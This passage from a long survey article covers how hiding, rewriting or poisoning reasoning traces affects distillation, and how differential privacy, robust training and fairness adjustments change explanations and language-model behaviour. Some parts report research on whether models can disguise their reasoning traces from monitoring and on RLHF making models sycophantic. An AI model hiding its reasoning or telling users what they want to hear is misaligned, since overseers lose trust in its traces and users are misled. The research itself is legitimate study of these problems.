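The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that hides its traces. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces when the rebuilding model had learned from R1, but training on R1's own traces, without GPT-5.4 mini, gave the same score. When the rebuilding model had learned from the weaker system instead, Qwen scored 31.6%, only three points more than with no further training. Zhang and colleagues expect rebuilding to help most when the teacher is far better than any open model. Their experiment could not test this because R1 and GPT-5.4 mini were about equally good.

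### Training the student further

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that distils a rival's model would probably go on to train the student model by reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each question many times and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The paper notes that earlier tests of defences, including Anthropic's, measured the student immediately after distillation.

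They distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model into two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on the Qwen model's full traces and the other on traces that a weak model had rebuilt from summaries. Then they trained both students by reinforcement learning on the same questions. The table averages the results on two harder sets of mathematics problems and shows GSM8K, an easier set, separately.

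| Traces used for distillation | Harder sets, before reinforcement learning | Harder sets, after | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 16.1% | 40.7% |
| Rebuilt from summaries | 10.4% | 21.8% | 36.7% |
| Full traces | 13.1% | 21.5% | 48.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed the gap between rebuilt and full traces on the harder problems. On GSM8K, the student trained on rebuilt traces did worse than one that had skipped distillation. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning fixed this, but a gap of about two points then opened on the harder problems. In this experiment, summaries were therefore nearly as useful as full traces, but only after another model expanded them. Training directly on the summaries gave no lasting gain, and neither did training on text that the expanding model wrote without them.

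This is probably because distillation and reinforcement learning improve different things. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct attempts, so it teaches the student little on problems it never solves. Distillation increases the number of problems that the student solves at least occasionally. A student that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 tries, compared with about 1% for a student that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A rough trace may be enough to produce the first successes, and reinforcement learning then makes them more frequent.

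Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini also worked about as well as those models' full traces. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini Flash 3.6 because they did not have its full traces. All the students were small and all the tasks were mathematical, so the result may not hold for a large student learning to write software.

### Rewriting and poisoning traces

Ding and colleagues tried to give readers more than a summary without giving competitors good training data. Their method, PART, removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. People can easily read a conclusion before its justification, but a model trained on this order has to produce each conclusion before working it out.

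They removed the self-talk because it has a large effect on training. If $p_i$ is the probability the student gives to token $i$ and $y$ is the teacher's actual token, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the student's raw outputs is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y.$$

With only two possible tokens, this is 0.005 when the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 and 1.62 when the probability is 0.1. Students predicted words like "Wait" poorly throughout training, so these words kept producing large updates although they add little to the argument.

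| Student | AIME 2024, original traces | AIME 2024, rewritten traces | Average of four tests, original | Average of four tests, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 15.0% | 8.8% | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 43.8% | 25.8% | 60.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 54.2% | 46.9% | 69.8% | 63.7% |

On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, the largest student's score fell from 54.17% to 46.88%, or about two problems in 30. More data did not make up for the rewriting. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 114,000 rewritten traces averaged 43.6% on the four tests, compared with 49.9% for the same model trained on 17,000 original ones.

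About 91% of the original passages had a close match in the rewritten traces, compared with 18% in summaries. In 31 questionnaires, most readers found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and more informative than summaries. But Ding and colleagues tested their student models only right after distillation. Reinforcement learning might undo this protection too, because rewritten traces contain much more of the reasoning than summaries do.

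Another approach, antidistillation sampling (Savani and colleagues, 2025), changes which tokens the teacher model generates in its reasoning trace so that a student model trained on them learns poorly. The method also makes the teacher less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues tested it with two student models and averaged their accuracy over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | Traces used for distillation | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
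|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| | Clean | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| | Poisoned, teacher 10% less accurate | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| | Poisoned, teacher 30% less accurate | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | None | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| | Clean | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| | Poisoned, teacher 10% less accurate | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| | Poisoned, teacher 30% less accurate | 14.0% | 21.4% |

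Reinforcement learning erased the poison's effect on the Qwen student, but clean traces had improved that student's final accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the poison had little benefit to remove. The Llama student had more to gain from clean traces, and the poison worked on it. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on poisoned traces did worse than one trained without the teacher's output. The paper's title overstates how easily this defence breaks, though few companies would accept a 10% loss of accuracy in their own product to use it.

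Poisoning reasoning traces to hinder distillation also makes them harder to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) shows that antidistillation sampling can produce ungrammatical text and loops of repeated words, such as "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" in a simple arithmetic problem. A related method, DOGe, retrains the teacher and produces traces that change topic abruptly. Competitors can detect such traces and filter them out, but ordinary customers still get the damaged text. Summaries are easier to read, but they can omit key steps or add claims that weren't in the trace.

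### Is a reasoning trace an explanation?

How much customers lose by not seeing the full trace also depends on whether it would have told them what drove the answer. Suppose the lender asks a language model to assess applications, and the trace for Ana's refusal discusses only her debts. If changing her first name would have turned the refusal into an approval, the trace left out part of the reason. The value of OpenAI's own monitoring depends on this too, since the company can learn what a model is doing from the trace only if the trace is faithful.

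Bogdan and colleagues (2025), whose work Hartman and colleagues build on, measured how much each sentence in a trace affects what follows. They found that a few sentences, which they call thought anchors, disproportionately influence the rest of the trace and the final answer. Many of these make a plan or express a doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", while many calculations just follow from earlier sentences. The trace is therefore part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike a SHAP report, which someone computes afterwards. But this method measures only the influence of sentences the model wrote, so it would miss the effect of Ana's name.

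In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI researchers tested whether models could follow instructions about what their reasoning traces could contain, an ability a model could use to disguise its reasoning. When GPT-5.2 Thinking was told to avoid a certain word, its trace contained the word, then an acknowledgment of the mistake, then the word four more times. Among open-weight models, larger ones had somewhat more control over their traces, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. These results make deliberate disguise less likely, but a trace can omit something that influenced the answer even if the model has no control over what it writes.

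A trace that is useful to a competitor may still be a poor explanation of how the model reached its answer. Training Llama on the rebuilt traces improved its JEEBench results as much as training it on R1's own. But another model wrote the rebuilt traces after seeing only the question, the answer and a summary, so they gave a convincing way to reach the answer rather than a record of R1's reasoning.

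The opposite can happen when a company edits a real trace. Hartman and colleagues propose a defence, TARS, that deletes thought anchors, the sentences that do most to determine the answer, starting with those that express doubts, make plans or check earlier work. They report that it hinders distillation but keeps the trace readable and the final answer unchanged. PART removes some of the same sentences when it cuts the self-talk. In both cases the customer gets a fluent argument for the right answer with some of its most influential sentences missing.

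## Do private, robust or fair models give worse explanations?

A developer who distrusts explanations produced after the fact can use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple models usually do about as well as neural networks and random forests on carefully prepared tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of past loans. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for this kind of data.

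### Are readable models less accurate?

Rudin's main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, takes more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS found three rules that perform about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS picks the list that minimizes

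$$\text{share of training records misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

so with $\lambda = 0.01$ it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one point of error.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, the opaque models were no more accurate than readable ones, and a readable model won a prize. In a project on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

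Rudin worked on all three projects, so they are not a neutral sample. COMPAS is also a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand, so a three-rule model that matches it may not match the best machine-learning model. Still, the evidence suggests that a lender with a few dozen meaningful columns of data should try a readable model before concluding that it needs an opaque one.

Readable models are at a greater disadvantage on images, where a pixel means nothing by itself and Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major performance gains. Some networks reduce this disadvantage by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. They are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, but the layers that compute the similarities are still opaque. Readable models also take more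 expertise and computation to build.

### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation for why accurate, readable models exist is that the data often allow many different models with almost the same accuracy. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $\hat f$ is the best model and $\tau$ a small tolerance, the set is

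$$\mathcal{R}(\tau) = \{f : \text{objective}(f) \le \text{objective}(\hat f) + \tau\}.$$

If the objective is the error rate and the best model errs on 10% of records, then with $\tau = 0.02$ the set contains every model that errs on at most 12%. A large and varied set probably includes a simple model.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied how a Rashomon set affects robustness and privacy, mainly using small decision trees. A single small tree reveals little about its training data, but an attacker can often fool it by changing a few entries in its input. A lender that has the whole set can respond by switching to another tree.

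Switching trees helps only if the new tree answers some of the attacked inputs differently. If two trees disagree on a share $H$ of these inputs, their error rates on them differ by at most $H$. For example, if an attack raises the deployed tree's error to 60%, a tree that gives the same answer on 95% of the attacked inputs still errs on at least 55%. In the experiments, trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree tended to withstand the attack better.

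The same variety exposes training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately when the trees differed a lot than when they were nearly alike. The researchers suggest that a lender can avoid most of this leak by keeping the set of trees to itself. Their robustness figures also favour the defender, because they come from testing the best available tree against an attack designed for a different tree.

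Hsu and colleagues argue that the set reveals less about whether a particular person was in the data. If one of $n$ records changes, raising the tolerance by $2/n$ is enough for the new set to include every model in the old one. With 10,000 records the increase is 0.0002, so Ana's record hardly matters. With the 100 records of the reconstruction experiment it is 0.02, as large as a typical tolerance, so the argument gives her little protection.

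### What private training does to explanations

Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, trained seven kinds of network on six image datasets and five time-series datasets, with and without differential privacy. Most private models had an $\varepsilon$ between 2.7 and 5, and three had 13 to 15. The table shows how much accuracy one of the networks, ResNet-50, lost with differential privacy.

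| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial time series with anomalies | 98.7% | 97.0% | 5.0 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 94.2% | 89.6% | 5.0 |
| Scanned documents | 90.5% | 72.6% | 5.0 |
| Photographs in 256 classes | 87.3% | 59.0% | 5.0 |
| Skin lesions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 4.7 |
| Artificial pictures of shapes | 90.2% | 86.2% | 4.6 |

Saifullah and colleagues then applied nine explanation methods to each model. One of their fidelity tests compares how far the model's confidence falls when the parts of an input that the explanation ranks highest are deleted with how far it falls when the lowest-ranked parts are deleted. A faithful explanation produces a large difference. Private models came last in almost every comparison. However, the paper mostly reports ranks, which show that fidelity fell but not by how much.

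Private models may give worse explanations partly because they are worse models. On a dataset of sensor readings from semiconductor wafers, five differently trained models had the same accuracy, 89.21%, so they probably gave every input the same answer, and there was little to explain. The artificial pictures are better evidence, because private training reduced accuracy on them by only four points and the researchers knew which shapes determined the class. Explanations of private models overlapped less with those shapes and often highlighted areas outside them. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that the noise added during training distorts the parameters in ways that later training never fully corrects.

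Methods that cover up whole patches of the input gave smoother explanations under differential privacy than gradient-based methods did, though a smooth explanation may still be wrong. The explanations were probably smoother because noise cancels out within a patch.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, compared explanations from private and ordinary models that classify chest X-rays, at $\varepsilon$ from 0.4 to 10. Most private models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but the average rank correlation between the private and ordinary models' explanations never exceeded 0.32, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels. This low agreement doesn't show that the private models' explanations are less faithful, because a private model may rely on different parts of the X-ray, and even two ordinary networks can learn different cues. Some of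 the figures are also hard to reconcile. Manna and Sett report that the models agreed on no more than half of the predictions in about 30% of cases, but two models that are each right about 95% of the time must agree at least 90% of the time.

DP also affects explanations that do not use gradients. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports that it harmed the explainability of decision trees trained on data held by several parties. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that add privacy noise when generating counterfactuals, and reports that the suggested changes grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, a refused applicant who could have qualified with 2,000 euros less debt might be told to repay 5,000.

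DP by definition limits how much each training record can influence a model. This conflicts with explanations that name the training records behind a decision, because they need individual records to have a noticeable influence. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) concludes that developers of private models must instead explain decisions through input features or the network's internal workings.

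### Readable and faithful are different things

Adversarial training often seems to improve explanations of image models. A robust network's gradient tends to follow the outline of the object, while an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) found that the link between robustness and readable gradients is strict for linear models and looser for neural networks. But a model with readable gradients may not be robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) shows that such gradients also appear after adversarial training with a very small limit on the size of the attack, which leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged and adds little robustness.

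Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both readability and faithfulness. They trained networks normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra step that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Then 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated the networks' gradient explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers measured faithfulness with a deletion test much like Saifullah and colleagues', in which higher scores are better.

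| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Students: enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Students: trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training raised the students' trust by about a full point on the five-point scale, but faithfulness barely changed, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell slightly. Clean accuracy fell by about ten points on both datasets. The students trusted the less accurate model's classifications more because its explanations looked better.

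Robust models' explanations also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to a picture. Robust models did worse on another measure, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. This may be partly because adversarial training makes outputs change less, which shrinks the denominator and raises the ratio.

An explanation can be clear and still tell the reader almost nothing. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look nearly identical because they show which part of the picture the network uses but not how it uses it.

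The improvement in readability may not extend beyond images. Cresswell cites work on text and audio in which robust features do not match patterns that people perceive, and warns that adversarial training in such fields can make explanations less faithful. Tests that combine robust training with explanation methods have given conflicting results. In the lender's data, a gradient is a list of a few dozen numbers, so people cannot read it as a picture.

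### Fair decisions and unequal explanations

An explanation method can be more faithful for some groups than for others. Cresswell cites two 2022 studies, by Balagopalan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, and the second found that such gaps are common when developers explain neural networks after training. Suppose LIME's simple formula reproduces the credit model's decision for 95% of older applicants and 85% of younger ones. Younger applicants would then be three times as likely to get an explanation that doesn't match the model's decision, even if the model were equally accurate for both groups.

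Methods that make a model fairer can also change its explanations. If a lender gives more weight to a small group's records during training, features that matter for that group become more important in the model. A faithful explanation should change when the model does, so this is not a loss of fidelity.

The problem is worse when the lender adjusts decisions after training. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.60 but lowers the threshold to 0.55 for applicants under 30 to equalize approval rates. Ana, 24, and Ben, 50, both score 0.57, so Ana gets the loan and Ben does not. If the average score is 0.50, the SHAP contributions add up to +0.07 for each. If Ana and Ben also have the same income and debts, they could receive almost the same explanation for opposite decisions.

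The lender can fix this by explaining the whole procedure, including the threshold. But then the explanation for Ben is that he would have been approved if he were under 30, and the lender may not be allowed to consider age.

### Manipulating an explanation

Someone can also make small changes to an input that greatly alter the explanation but leave the prediction the same, as in a 2019 study by Ghorbani and colleagues that Cresswell cites. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two features, income and savings, each scaled from 0 to 1. Ana has 0.50 for income and 0.49 for savings, so a gradient explanation gives all the credit to income. If her savings rise to 0.51, her score moves only from 0.50 to 0.51, but all the credit goes to savings.

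An attacker can look for such points much as PGD looks for adversarial examples, by maximizing the change in the explanation while keeping the decision fixed. Bhusal and colleagues proved that, for a model with a single layer, the change in a gradient explanation is at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|,$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $H$ is the function that turns the weighted sum into a score, and $x'$ is the altered input. The explanation is harder to manipulate if the score curves gently. Ana's score has a sharp corner where income equals savings, so no such limit applies there. Robust training may help by smoothing the model, but random noise, which Bhusal and colleagues used, is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

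The lender can be the attacker. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the bias. Both methods test a model on artificial variations of an application, and many of these are unlike any real one, such as a 22-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. A dishonest lender can train a second classifier to tell these variations from real applications. The model then decides by ethnic group for real applicants and by some harmless feature for the artificial ones. Because LIME fits its formula mostly to the artificial ones, its explanation names the harmless feature.

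Protecting the model's training data or making the model robust would not expose this trick. An auditor would do better to compare the model's decisions on real applications from similar people in different groups, because its bias appears in those decisions.

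## Do language models show the same tradeoffs?

A language model writes text instead of choosing among a few classes, so researchers measure the four properties differently. To test privacy, they check whether a model reproduces passages from its training data or reveals personal details that a user gave it earlier in the conversation. To test fairness, they look for stereotypes in the text it writes or in the sentences it assigns the highest probability. Robustness usually means that the model keeps refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to get around the refusal (jailbreaks), though some tests still make small changes to the input, such as misspelling words. The nearest thing to an explanation is the reasoning trace, which companies mostly hide. A conflict that appears in a credit model may therefore not appear in a chatbot, even if both experiments use the same names for the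 properties.

### A model with differential privacy from the start

Developers pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens of general text, then fine-tune it on much smaller datasets. Using DP only during fine-tuning does not protect people whose data was in the pretraining text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses DP-SGD throughout the pretraining of a Google model with 1 billion parameters. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ at $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, but it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person.

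Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post announcing VaultGemma that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many. The guarantee therefore protects a phone number on one web page much better than one on hundreds of pages. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Under the general rule for groups of records, the limit for seven copies together is $\varepsilon = 14$, with a larger $\delta$.

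Private training needs very large batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradients. Each step used about 518,000 sequences and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, so after averaging over the batch, the noise on each parameter was about a millionth of the limit. According to Sinha and McKenna, developers with a fixed amount of computing power should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than in ordinary training.

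To test memorization, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, even when they allowed small differences, but detected some in every ordinary Gemma model. The next table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two ordinary models: a newer Gemma of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

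| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes this as the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which tests specific facts, and DP makes rare facts hard to learn. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2's data and training recipe rather than from privacy.

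Fine-tuning with DP also reduces the accuracy of small models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.2-1B was 77.1% accurate at sorting news by topic at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 90.1% without DP. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3%, where guessing among the three options gives about 33%. Tightening the privacy budget from $\varepsilon = 8$ to $\varepsilon = 3$ lowered accuracy by only about two more points on each test, far less than the drop from adopting DP at all.

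### Does private pretraining reduce stereotypes?

In classifiers, DP-SGD often reduces accuracy most for small groups, because clipping and noise weaken the influence of their records. In a language model, the same effect could weaken stereotypes, or it could make the model learn less from the rarer texts that contradict them. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma with two ordinary Gemma models on ten benchmarks covering four kinds of task.

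In sentence scoring, the model writes nothing. The researchers take two sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, and calculate how probable the model considers each one:

$$\text{sentence score} = \frac{\ln q_1 + \ln q_2 + \dots + \ln q_n}{n}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability the model gives the sentence's $i$-th token after reading the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, keeps long sentences from scoring lower just for being long. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral.

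| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nine kinds of bias | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that depend on knowledge of occupations | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar settles | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

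VaultGemma was closest to neutral on the first four tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise keep a model from memorizing frequent pairings of groups with stereotyped traits, but that this makes no difference when grammar determines what a pronoun refers to. In those cases, however, all three models preferred the stereotyped sentence about 62% of the time, so stereotypes evidently influenced these scores too, and DP did not weaken their influence.

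A weak model can also look neutral, because choosing at random would give a score of 50. On StereoSet's next-sentence task, VaultGemma chose a meaningful sentence over an unrelated one 86.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% and 90.3% for the other two models. These differences are small, but so are some of the differences in stereotyping.

The improvement was inconsistent when the models wrote text. Tenorio and colleagues had them complete prompts about men and women and about Black and White people, then compared the results using automatic classifiers. VaultGemma had the smallest gap between groups in three of four comparisons of how favourably the text portrayed people, but in none of the four comparisons of how positive its tone was. On one set of prompts, it wrote less toxic text than the ordinary models. For example, 3.0% of its completions about Black people were toxic, compared with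 5.3% and 5.6% for the ordinary models.

The tests of decisions were mostly uninformative. Given census records as text, the models predicted incomes at about chance level unless the prompt included solved examples, and the racial gaps depended more on which examples the researchers chose than on the model. On criminal records and German credit data, the models tended to give everyone the same answer. On BBQ, a test of bias with three options per question, VaultGemma was right 31% to 36% of the time, which is about chance level.

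These results come from a single private model, and neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 is the same size as VaultGemma but belongs to a newer family, while Gemma 2 belongs to the same family but has twice as many parameters. Tenorio and colleagues also cite experiments by Srivastava and colleagues (2024) in which DP during fine-tuning made models write more stereotypes, so the direction of the effect may depend on when in training DP is applied.

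### Private models make more false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that when private models haven't learned a fact, they tend to invent something rather than leave it out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose pretraining data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics and 231 on science topics that were written after 2020. The fine-tuned models then wrote articles from the titles alone. Another language model split each article into individual claims and checked them against the real article.

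| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims by 4.8 points, and DP at $\varepsilon = 16$ cut this gain to 0.9 points. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning, although this drop could be due to chance.

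All four drops from ordinary to private fine-tuning are statistically significant if each generated article counts as a separate observation, but articles on the same topic are not really independent. When Ramesh and colleagues compared only the worst article on each topic, the drop at $\varepsilon = 16$ on AI topics was no longer significant ($p = 0.079$), but the other three remained significant.

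The models often made the same errors from one attempt to the next. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google, the ordinary model correctly described it as a model but got its purpose wrong. Both private models described it as a video game and repeated invented details about its enemies or its developer.

Five graduate students in computer science checked claims from 30 pairs of articles. Among the articles that the automatic check had rated highly, they found support in the real article for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at $\varepsilon = 16$. Their judgments of individual claims often differed from the automatic check's, but both methods found more errors in the private model's claims.

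Perplexity, the usual measure of quality in language models, would not have shown this. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. GPT-J often had lower perplexity after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, yet got fewer facts right. *LLM-CEG* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing private language models, reports that DP improved both privacy and quality. The advantage of a membership attack fell from 0.358 to at most 0.10, and perplexity fell from 180 to about 120. The comparison model had almost completely memorized its training data, so DP probably helped by preventing overfitting. The lower perplexity does not show that the private models were more accurate about facts.

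### Why private training produces errors

Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spreads the model's predictions over more tokens. They measured this with the effective vocabulary size, $e^H$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities $p_i$. Suppose the next word should be a company's name, and an ordinary model gives the right name a probability of 85% and three wrong names 5% each, for an effective vocabulary size of 1.8. If private training changes the probabilities to 55% and 15% each, the effective vocabulary size rises to 3.3, and a model that samples from these probabilities will pick a wrong name 45% of the time instead of 15%.

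Flatter predictions do little harm if the right name is still the most probable and the developer samples at a low temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely. At the temperature of 0.3 that Ramesh and colleagues used, the private model in this example would pick the right name 96% of the time. The larger danger is that private training changes which name is most probable.

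The experiments fit this account. On Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's original training data, private fine-tuning flattened the predictions but mostly preserved the order of the likely tokens, and the share of correct claims hardly changed (30.4% without DP, 30.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$). On the new articles, errors increased, and the private and ordinary models' sets of likely tokens overlapped slightly less than on the original articles (0.62 against 0.70, where 1 means identical sets).

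The researchers also tested a tiny model that predicts each word from the previous one, trained on 200 true statements that each name a person, a food and a place. Adding noise to its word counts, as a privacy-preserving method would, made it produce more false statements, because the noise gave some probability to combinations that never occurred in the data.

DP can increase how often a fact must appear in the training data before a model learns it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeating some of them up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below it learned none of the facts. These numbers do not carry over directly to large-scale training. VaultGemma has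 a much stricter privacy budget but still learned many facts, because its batches and training data were much larger.

But it made more errors than ordinary models when Ramesh and colleagues had it write Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
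| Science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Older Wikipedia articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

The differences between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models are all statistically significant. On articles about science topics, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which came out before the articles were written. VaultGemma's training data probably included them, so private pretraining seems to have kept it from learning much of their content.

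### What training on human preferences changes

Most chatbots go through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to write the kind they prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested the side effects on three Pythia models and Llama-7B, older open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied two standard methods of preference training. The preferences came from a general dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

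| What the test measures | Average change | Stage that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotyped statements | +150% | Imitation |
| Picking the true answer among common misconceptions | −25% | Imitation |
| Revealing details that a user asked it to keep private | +12% | Preference training |
| Failing to recognize that an action is wrong | −31% | Both |
| Toxic language | Negligible | – |

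These changes are relative to the starting level. For example, agreement with stereotyped statements rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Preference training can turn people's slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. A reward model scores answers so that the probability of people preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})$. If people prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the agreeable answer scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. Training then maximizes the score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$ this factor is 7.6, so a model that agreed half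 the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can bias the reward toward agreement and proposes ways to detect and reduce the effect.

This mechanism fits the rise in privacy leakage, which came mainly from preference training. It explains less of the rise in stereotyping, most of which happened earlier, when the models were only imitating preferred answers. The stereotype test also requires a yes-or-no answer, so a model that has become more likely to say yes in general will look more biased even if it doesn't write more stereotypes on its own.

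In other tests, chatbots protected some information better. In *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), the chat version of Llama-2 reproduced far fewer email addresses from its likely training data than the version without chat training. The researchers prompted both versions with the text that comes before an address in a collection of emails from Enron, an American energy company. Longer prompts produced more addresses from the plain version but not from the chat version. Li and colleagues instead tested whether a model repeats a secret from the current conversation. A developer can therefore train a model to withhold memorized addresses and still make it too likely to repeat what a user has just told it. The chat training probably did not erase the addresses from the parameters, whereas DP would have limited their influence from the start.

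### Privacy awareness against fairness awareness

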